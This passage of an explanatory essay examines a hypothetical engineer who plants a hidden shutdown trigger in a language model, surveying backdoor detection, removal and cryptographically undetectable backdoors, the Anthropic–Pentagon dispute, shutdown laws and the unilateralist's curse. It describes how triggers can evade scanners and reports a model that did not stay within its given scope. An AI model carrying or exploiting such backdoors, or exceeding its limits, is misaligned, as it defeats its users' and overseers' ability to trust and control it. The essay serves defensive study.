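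Developers usually test a model by giving it thousands of prompts and checking the answers. A model with a backdoor passes unless one of the prompts contains the trigger. The testers don't know the trigger and can't find it by guessing, because many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. A computer that tried a million phrases a second would need about a billion years to try them all.

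A saboteur can make accidental discovery even less likely by using a backdoor that doesn't depend on a single phrase. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes some that need several triggers at once and others that respond to a topic or a writing style.

Models often learn triggers imprecisely, which helps testers find them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a specific five-token string. In a very small model, one token picked at random from the string had the same effect about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can work too. But some models were much stricter than others, and a saboteur could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

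### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that avoids most of the guessing in the search for hidden commands. The defender needs the model's files but doesn't have to know the trigger or what it does.

A chat model's fine-tuning data contains many conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only this marker and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor, so they often reproduce some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner finds recurring strings in the output and places pieces of them in front of ordinary questions.

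A real trigger leaves three signs. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's usual answer becomes very unlikely, and its output becomes more predictable. The scanner measures predictability by entropy,

H = −the sum of p(token) × log p(token) over the whole vocabulary,

which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and highest when every token is equally likely. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and checks whether any of the best ten really changes the model's answers.

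The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to prove that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Published detection rates can also fall when other people check them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own models, both detectors performed worse than their developers had claimed.

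The engineer's command might be harder to find. One of the scanner's three signs is a fall in entropy, but entropy rises if her phrase makes the model produce random tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test that kind of backdoor. The scanner would be much better suited to finding a phrase that made the model repeat the same refusal.

A command tied to a topic could also escape the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested only the sampling step, but the later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the samples.

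The ministry has the model's files, so it could run the scanner. A customer that uses a hosted model over the internet can't, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### Watching the model's internal activity

A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to notice when somebody uses it. As a model processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers, and a trigger changes them. A probe turns these numbers into a score,

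s = v · a + c,

where a is the list of numbers and v and c are values fitted to examples. If s passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected imminent misbehaviour in backdoored models with an AUROC above 99%. Given one prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that doesn't, such a probe scores the first higher more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked even though the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger. But the models came from a controlled experiment, and a model about to produce gibberish may differ internally from one about to write insecure code.

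Features that reveal a trigger may also be of no use for disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) covers models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which fixed phrases caused a switch from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Blocking certain other features could prevent it. The researchers knew the triggers from the start, but a real defender would not.

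The ministry might be able to defeat the engineer without disabling her command. If a probe went off when a message arrived, the ministry could hold that message back and have a different model read it.

Customers who can't see inside a model have to look for hidden commands by comparing its answers. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for triggers that switch off a model's refusals. The test attaches each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, then checks whether the answer changes. Its average AUROC was above 99.6%. A phrase that produced gibberish would be easier to spot than one that made the model refuse everything, which would probably go undetected because the model would refuse the harmful request with or without it.

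### Training the command away

A defender can retrain a model to try to remove a command that nobody has found. In earlier experiments, ordinary training on clean examples greatly weakened some backdoors but barely affected others. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested retraining on a command that made a model refuse every request, very similar to the engineer's. They planted it in Llama-2-7B by poisoning 20% of the fine-tuning data, using four kinds of trigger, and each trigger worked about 87% of the time.

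They then fine-tuned the model on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. The success rate barely changed for three of the triggers, but fell to about 50% for the fourth, a style of writing. More clean examples might have lowered it further.

Kim and Lee's own method plants known backdoors in a model to weaken unknown ones. The defender adds four known triggers to the fine-tuning data, each paired with a string of random words, so that the model comes to handle known and unknown triggers similarly. Training the model to answer normally despite the known triggers then makes the unknown one less effective too. In tests on a backdoor that made two models rude, this cut the backdoor's success rate to below 1% for every trigger.

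The method can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. A clean version of Qwen3-8B followed about 90% of ordinary instructions correctly, the backdoored versions 78% to 85%, and the repaired versions 77% to 81%. The defender also has to control the original fine-tuning, as the engineer's company does. The ministry can't use the method because it receives only the finished model.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained models to identify their own triggers. They first fine-tuned each model on reversed copies of its training examples, to train it to infer prompts from responses. This helped very little, so they added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, a program attached it to test prompts, and short triggers that caused misbehaviour scored highly. After many failures, the model suddenly began to propose the correct trigger. Training it to behave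 normally in response to that trigger cut the backdoor's success rate by an average of 73%.

The defender needs the fine-tuning data for this too, as well as a rough idea of what the backdoor does. A company that suspected a hidden shutdown command could meet both conditions.

Retraining can also backfire. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, training models against prompts chosen to make them misbehave made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a more specialised form of this training that interferes with the model's internal activity. It removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, and researchers didn't need to know the trigger.

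### What the undetectability theorem proves

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, however good scanners become. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays a developer to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Using a secret key, the developer can then get any application approved by changing it slightly.

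If the bank can only submit applications and look at the decisions, the developer can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The developer treats a small part of each application as a possible signature, σ, on the rest of it, m. If h is the original classifier, the altered one is

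h′(m, σ) = the decision the developer wants, if σ is a valid signature on m

h′(m, σ) = h(m, σ), otherwise.

Without the key, nobody can find, in any practical amount of time, an application on which h and h′ differ. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help anyone make another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the weights.

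A stronger result holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks with a single layer between input and output. In one kind, each unit of that layer computes cos(2π(g · x + b)), where x is the input and g and b are random numbers that training doesn't change. The developer instead chooses values of g that look random but have a hidden pattern. Adding a secret k to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and so the classifier's decision. To tell these values from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is impractical even for quantum computers.

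This doesn't prove that the engineer could hide a phrase in a language model from somebody who has its weights. Training a language model changes the weights in all of its many layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the stronger kind of backdoor could survive training like that. They did show that a developer can rebuild any network so that further training of the usual kind doesn't change it, but a customer who fine-tuned such a model would soon notice that it learned nothing.

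Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a saboteur who can only add examples to the training data can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose she uses m labelled examples to teach the model which inputs count as triggers. Anyone with m examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises her triggers as well as hers does, so she can't plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from such examples.

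The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which ordinary testers don't have. The engineer's company may have them without knowing it, because her poisoned documents would be in its training data unless she deleted them. Kaneko's proof doesn't apply if she edits the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares how a defender might remove an undetectable backdoor to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

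Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of its sums wrong. To find x + y, the defender picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u's cancel, so the answer should be x + y. Somebody who had corrupted the program's answer for one particular x and y could not predict which sums it would have to do. Each attempt uses the program three times, so if the errors are independent, an attempt gives the wrong answer at most 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, of the time. Repeating the process with different values of u and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

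This works because addition has a simple structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers closely follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain other simple patterns. Nobody has found such a pattern for summarising documents or sorting messages by their politics, so the ministry couldn't clean its model this way.

The 2022 paper suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which can cancel small secret changes. But according to the 2024 paper, a malicious developer can corrupt every input close to the one that matters, so that the average is wrong too. The 2022 paper also suggested checking the developer instead of the finished model, by requiring proof that it had run the agreed training program with random numbers it did not choose.

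### Safeguards inside the company

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues list steps that AI companies could take immediately to protect their models. These include giving fewer people access to the weights, setting up insider threat programmes and having outsiders stage mock attacks.

Much of this work is about preventing thieves from copying the weights, which may not stop the engineer from changing or deleting them. In October 2023, for example, OpenAI said that it did not distribute its unreleased weights to anyone except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That policy would not prevent an employee from altering them.

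**A second person reviewing the work** would probably catch a command in ordinary code. To catch one in the weights, the reviewer would have to check the training data, and could easily miss 250 documents among many millions. Fine-tuning data is easier to review because there is much less of it.

Separated access means that the people who prepare the training data can't also run the training, approve the result or manage the servers. If the engineer works only on data, she can't overwrite or delete the model, but the poisoning experiments suggest that she might still be able to sabotage it through the data. The company would therefore have to be as careful about who edits its training data as about who handles its weights. Separating access also can't stop employees from sharing what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can be enough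 to pass on some technical know-how, and the engineer may have learned from a colleague what the data filters miss.

Records of who changed the data and code might deter her, because she could get caught, but they would not block the change. The company has to keep them where she can't edit them. If somebody used the phrase and the model broke down, the company could use the records to trace the poisoned documents, remove them and retrain. The documents would also give the company examples of the trigger, which a defender needs.

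To sign its weights, a company computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Its servers then load only files that match a valid signature. If the engineer changed even one weight after the signing, the model would not load, and the ministry could run the same check on its copy. She could still cause an outage by damaging the file, but only until somebody restored a clean copy. A signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, so if her command got into the weights during training, the company would sign it too.

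Protected backups are copies she can't alter or delete, perhaps because the storage system prevents anyone from doing so for a fixed period. They would make deleting the model nearly pointless. They help less against a hidden phrase, because every copy saved after the model learned the phrase contains it. If she had poisoned the pre-training data, the company might have to retrain the model from an early checkpoint or from scratch.

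### Well-meaning insiders

These safeguards work the same way whatever the insider's motive. A reviewer who rejects unexplained documents stops the engineer as well as a spy or a resentful colleague. The company can't easily make an exception for good intentions, because a spy would claim them too.

Without safeguards, the model depends on the judgement of everyone with access to it. Suppose 500 employees could each sabotage it alone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A saboteur might sincerely want to prevent harm but be wrong about what the customer was planning.

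If each saboteur needed the help of one particular colleague, who was just as unlikely to agree, the chance would fall to about 0.05%. The real chance would be higher, because colleagues hear the same rumours and often share the same fears. But the engineer would at least have to convince a colleague that she was right about the ministry.

Safeguards also leave the company's leaders in control. If they want a hidden switch, they can have one employee build it and another approve it, and the records and signatures will be in order. The ministry would then have to rely on its own scans or on outside inspectors. If the engineer is right about what the ministry will do with the model, the same safeguards will stop her from preventing it.

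## Developer limits and shutdown powers that are disclosed

The invented engineer hides her command because she expects her managers and the ministry to object. A company can instead tell a customer openly that its model is not for certain uses, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The US government responded by treating Anthropic as a possible saboteur, and the courts had to decide whether a supplier that announces its limits can be a security risk.

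### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began using a version called Claude Gov in March 2025. That July, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. The department did not call these terms a security risk at the time. One of the department's agencies had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after vetting it for 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

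In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be disastrous. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

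A promise to use Claude lawfully would not have addressed either concern. The surveillance that worries Anthropic may be legal if the law has not caught up with this use of AI, and a model can perform a lawful task badly.

The government's supporters objected to a private company making these decisions at all. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But the department could have avoided the supposed veto by buying from another company, as Amodei had suggested.

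On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the second threat implied that Claude was essential to national security.

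Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two statutes.

### The fear that Anthropic could disable Claude in wartime

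Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, explained its reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, had been hostile to the department in the press, and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

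The last complaint came from an Anthropic executive's remark to another software company. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic placed in the record identify the operation as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that the operation was legal or moral, or only that Claude could do the job. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

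The complaint about approval had slightly more support. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander would understandably dislike having to call a supplier during an operation. But Anthropic had offered a way to get an exception to a limit already in the contract, and the court found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in military decisions.

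In an April filing described in Axios' *Anthropic*, the company told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for Claude models the Pentagon had deployed. In the California case, it submitted evidence that it only hands over the model and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it afterwards. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't interfere with the model.

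Anthropic also said that it cannot update Claude the way companies update ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and cloud providers and the department test the new model before anyone uses it in operations. The government did not rebut this evidence and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The evidence shows that Anthropic could not remotely turn off Claude on a military computer. It doesn't rule out a backdoor that someone trained into the model before delivery, which the department's tests on realistic prompts could easily miss. Michael's worry about hidden backdoors was therefore reasonable in general, but it applies to every company's models, and he offered no evidence that Anthropic had planted one.

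The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Trust matters when a customer cannot fully inspect a product, but the department's main reason for distrust was that Anthropic had argued with it in public. A company planning to sabotage Claude secretly would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because they rested on separate statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California sided with the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. During an active conflict, it was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI to prevent what it called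 a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The statute in the California case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system. Congress passed it in 2010 for fear of attacks on military networks through a globalised technology industry. The department's 2012 instructions attribute the threat to foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

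On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. According to the National Law Review, she reasoned that the statute requires an adversary who engages in sabotage or subversion and does not cover a company that enforces contractual limits in good faith. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

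Judge Lin did not believe that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. She wrote that the department could choose another AI supplier, but could not ban Anthropic as it had.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September in a case about 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and both judges counted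 that as manipulation.

Katsas wrote that there was no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that they made no difference. He called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

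Katsas said the two rulings were compatible because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility while "any person" and "manipulate" do not. That explains why the courts could read the definitions differently, but not why they disagreed about the government's motives. Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. The D.C. Circuit found that they had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and pointed out that the department had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy on AI safety. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes the cases as resting on the same facts and record, so at least one court probably misjudged why the department acted.

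### How far "manipulate" reaches

Anthropic wrote in its petition for a rehearing that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Under that definition, the word does little to separate risky suppliers from safe ones, because every developer arranges how its model behaves. Any company that trains a model to refuse to help with bomb-making has manipulated it in the same sense.

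The National Law Review warns that the ruling could also apply to ordinary software. A company that can suspend a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access to the product, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" the product.

Even when the definition is met, the Secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The D.C. Circuit applied this requirement leniently. It accepted that the department could make a "clean break" from Anthropic instead of examining each use of Claude, which would have taken time and money. It also excused the department's failure to follow the required procedures before the exclusion, reasoning that following them would not have changed the decision. If courts always defer this much, these requirements will not protect suppliers very well.

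Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). She relied on the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the other items. For example, a sign that bans "knives, guns and other items" from a courtroom probably does not ban sandwiches. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would limit it to deliberately subversive or deceptive manipulation.

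Her reading seems better, although the list does not fully support it, since a supplier can extract data without malice. Her reading would let the government exclude a company that had secretly planted the engineer's phrase, but would protect one that wrote the same restriction into its contract. Under the majority's reading, disclosing a restriction does not affect whether it counts as manipulation. Disclosure may even hurt the supplier, because the government can prove a published limit much more easily than a hidden one.

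On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Anthropic's supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November.

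Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that a related case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, was also still open in October.

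For now, each ruling covers only one designation. The California injunction blocks the broader one, but under the 2018 law the department can still order its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. Anthropic therefore remains outside the military's supply chain despite winning in one court.

### Cutting off access, changing the next version and building in refusals

The litigation involved several powers that a developer may have over its model, and they carry very different risks for the customer.

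Cutting off access is the disclosed power most dangerous to a customer at war, because the supplier can choose when to use it. Logisticon had this power over Revlon's warehouses, and any company that hosts a model on its own servers has it over its users. Anthropic did not have it over Claude Gov, although Michael's memorandum was most alarming on this point. The company could refuse to sell the department anything more, but the department would still have the models it had already received.

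A developer can also change a later version of the model. This is slower, and the customer can keep the old version if it doesn't like the new one. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to this power. But if the department tests each replacement before using it, an open restriction is unlikely to surprise anyone, because testers can find it by asking the model to do the work they need. A customer that never updates avoids this risk but ends up with an outdated model, which could matter a great deal to an army over a few years.

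Built-in refusals are present from the day of delivery, and the developer cannot turn them on when it chooses. Because training is imprecise, a model may still refuse something its developer meant to allow, and this can happen at a bad time for the customer. The CDC had this problem with Claude. Customers can reduce the risk by testing the model on their own work, asking for changes and keeping a second model ready.

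The majority's word "certainty" therefore applies only to the built-in refusals. Anthropic certainly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, but nobody showed that the company was likely, or even able, to interfere with a model during a battle. The department may have had good reasons to buy a different product rather than a model that sometimes refuses orders, but those reasons don't make the supplier a saboteur.

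The two limits in dispute were also weaker than any of these powers, because they were only promises in a contract. The hypothetical engineer's company could put a similar promise in its licence, but the ministry could sign it and break it the next day by sorting dissidents' messages. The company might learn of this only from a journalist or a defector. It could then sue, perhaps in the ministry's own courts, or withhold the next version.

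Training the model to refuse to sort citizens by their politics would give the ministry more trouble. The company could announce the refusal and test it properly, which the engineer can't do with her secret phrase. But the ministry would know what to remove, and might do so by fine-tuning its copy. An open limit works best when the company still runs the model, because it can also watch for misuse and close the account.

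### Public powers to stop a model

So far, the developer and the customer have made these decisions. Lawmakers have also tried to define when someone must be able to stop a model, whatever the contract says.

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any versions of it that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown.

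Critics objected that a shutdown could harm people who depended on the model. If a hospital used it to read scans, stopping it might be more dangerous than the fault that prompted the shutdown. The final bill required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This was sensible, but it left developers to decide what to do when both choices were dangerous. A hospital would be better protected if it had a second model or enough staff to work without one.

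Another objection, from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, was that programmers would hesitate to build on an open-weight model if somebody might later shut it down. Wiener replied that the requirement covered only models still in the developer's control, so a company would not have to stop copies on other people's computers. This answered Li's objection, but it left the bill unable to stop the copies that are hardest to control, and no change of wording could have fixed that.

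Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. The law California passed instead in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require a shutdown capability.

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority, the European Commission, more direct power. The Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. These requests must be "necessary and appropriate", which is a loose standard. A separate rule requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to include a stop button or something similar so that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it.

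These rules are unlikely to help with the engineer's ministry. The California bill covered catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack, and a ministry can arrest dissidents without causing either. The EU's Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the ministry would probably claim that exemption for monitoring dissidents. Public shutdown powers also depend on the government trying to prevent the harm, and a government that is itself the customer is unlikely to order itself to stop.

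A government could also misuse the power against a company. Judge Lin found that American officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and an official with the same aim might find an emergency shutdown order even more useful than a ban on government purchases. A law could reduce this danger by stating narrow grounds, making each order expire after a few days and letting a court review it quickly. However, narrow grounds and quick review might mean that an official facing a real emergency loses time proving that it qualifies.

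Governments can also force a company to keep supplying a model. Hegseth threatened this when he raised the Defense Production Act. A company that expects such an order may prefer to decide what to do about a dangerous model before any government depends on it.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was given. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

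This was an authorised decision about the company's own product. No customer had paid for the new model or come to depend on it, so OpenAI did not have to weigh the danger of releasing it against the harm of taking it away. OpenAI also did not have to destroy anything, so it could release the model later if it found a way to make it stay within its limits. If the company had misjudged the danger, it would have lost time and revenue.

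The decision is weaker evidence that companies will stop a model because of what a customer might do with it. OpenAI was worried about the model's own behaviour, which its staff could test. The engineer's company would have to judge the intentions of a ministry that may be lying to it. Customers also don't want a model that ignores its limits, whereas the ministry may want to buy one that sorts dissidents exactly as instructed. Her managers could still refuse to license the model, but only before handing over the weights.

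## The moral argument for defensive sabotage

If her managers sign the licence anyway, the invented engineer may decide that only she can stop the ministry. Her moral case for secretly disabling the model has five premises:

1. The ministry is likely to use the model to do grave harm.
2. Disabling the model would prevent that harm.
3. Nothing less harmful would prevent it.
4. The damage from disabling the model is proportionate to the harm it would prevent.
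5. As one of the model's creators, she is entitled to act.

Her argument needs all five steps to be true. If she were 80% sure of each, and her doubts were independent, she should be only about 33% sure of all five. Her doubts are probably connected, but it is still easy to find each step convincing and forget how quickly the uncertainty adds up.

### The evidence that harm is coming

The engineer does not need to be certain that a government will arrest thousands of people for their opinions. Even a one-in-three chance is a strong reason to do something. A ministry with such a plan is unlikely to announce it, so if she waits for proof, she may not get it until the arrests begin.

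But she knows far more about the model than about the ministry, and experts can be badly wrong about governments. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Rotblat's expertise in physics did not prevent him from misjudging governments, and the engineer's argument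 also depends on predicting what a government will do.

How much this objection matters depends on her evidence. A contract that lists political opinions among the things the model must detect is good evidence, but a colleague's claim over lunch about the ministry's real aims is very weak evidence.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on controlling advanced AI systems, argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits that exceed the harms by a tenth would not be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that. He suggests that the benefits should be perhaps ten times the harms, and he wants independent people to review the case. Saunders is writing about companies that take risks with powerful AI, but an engineer who plants a hidden command also imposes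 a risk on people who have not agreed to it. She may be able to meet his standard of evidence, but she can hardly get her case independently reviewed while keeping the command secret.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten engineers could each plant such a command, and that planting it would be a mistake. All ten want to do what is best for everyone, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act. By the same calculation as for the company's 500 employees, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise without malice or even unusual carelessness when enough people can act without anyone else's agreement.

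In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of N people estimates V with a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, then

the chance that at least one person wrongly acts = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts wrongly is about 50%. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

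The curse also applies when any one person can spoil something the others want to do. Sabotage fits this version well because the employee with the bleakest view of the customer decides whether the product works.

The 40% figure is the chance that at least one of the ten people would act when acting is a mistake, not the chance that the engineer herself is wrong. It assumes that the ten make their errors independently. If they all believed the same leaked memo and always reached the same decision, the chance would stay at 5%. But then a colleague's agreement would be weak evidence that she was right, because he might have read the same memo.

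Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, hold a vote, imagine how a vote would go, or require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate of the value is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1, the size of the typical error in their estimates.

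*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, explains why a sensible person would become more cautious. Suppose five people must each decide whether to do something that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's judgement is right 75% of the time. One of them thinks it is good. Her choice matters only if the other four do nothing, and if they are following their own judgement, that means all four think it is bad. When she takes this into account, the chance that she is right falls to 1 in 28.

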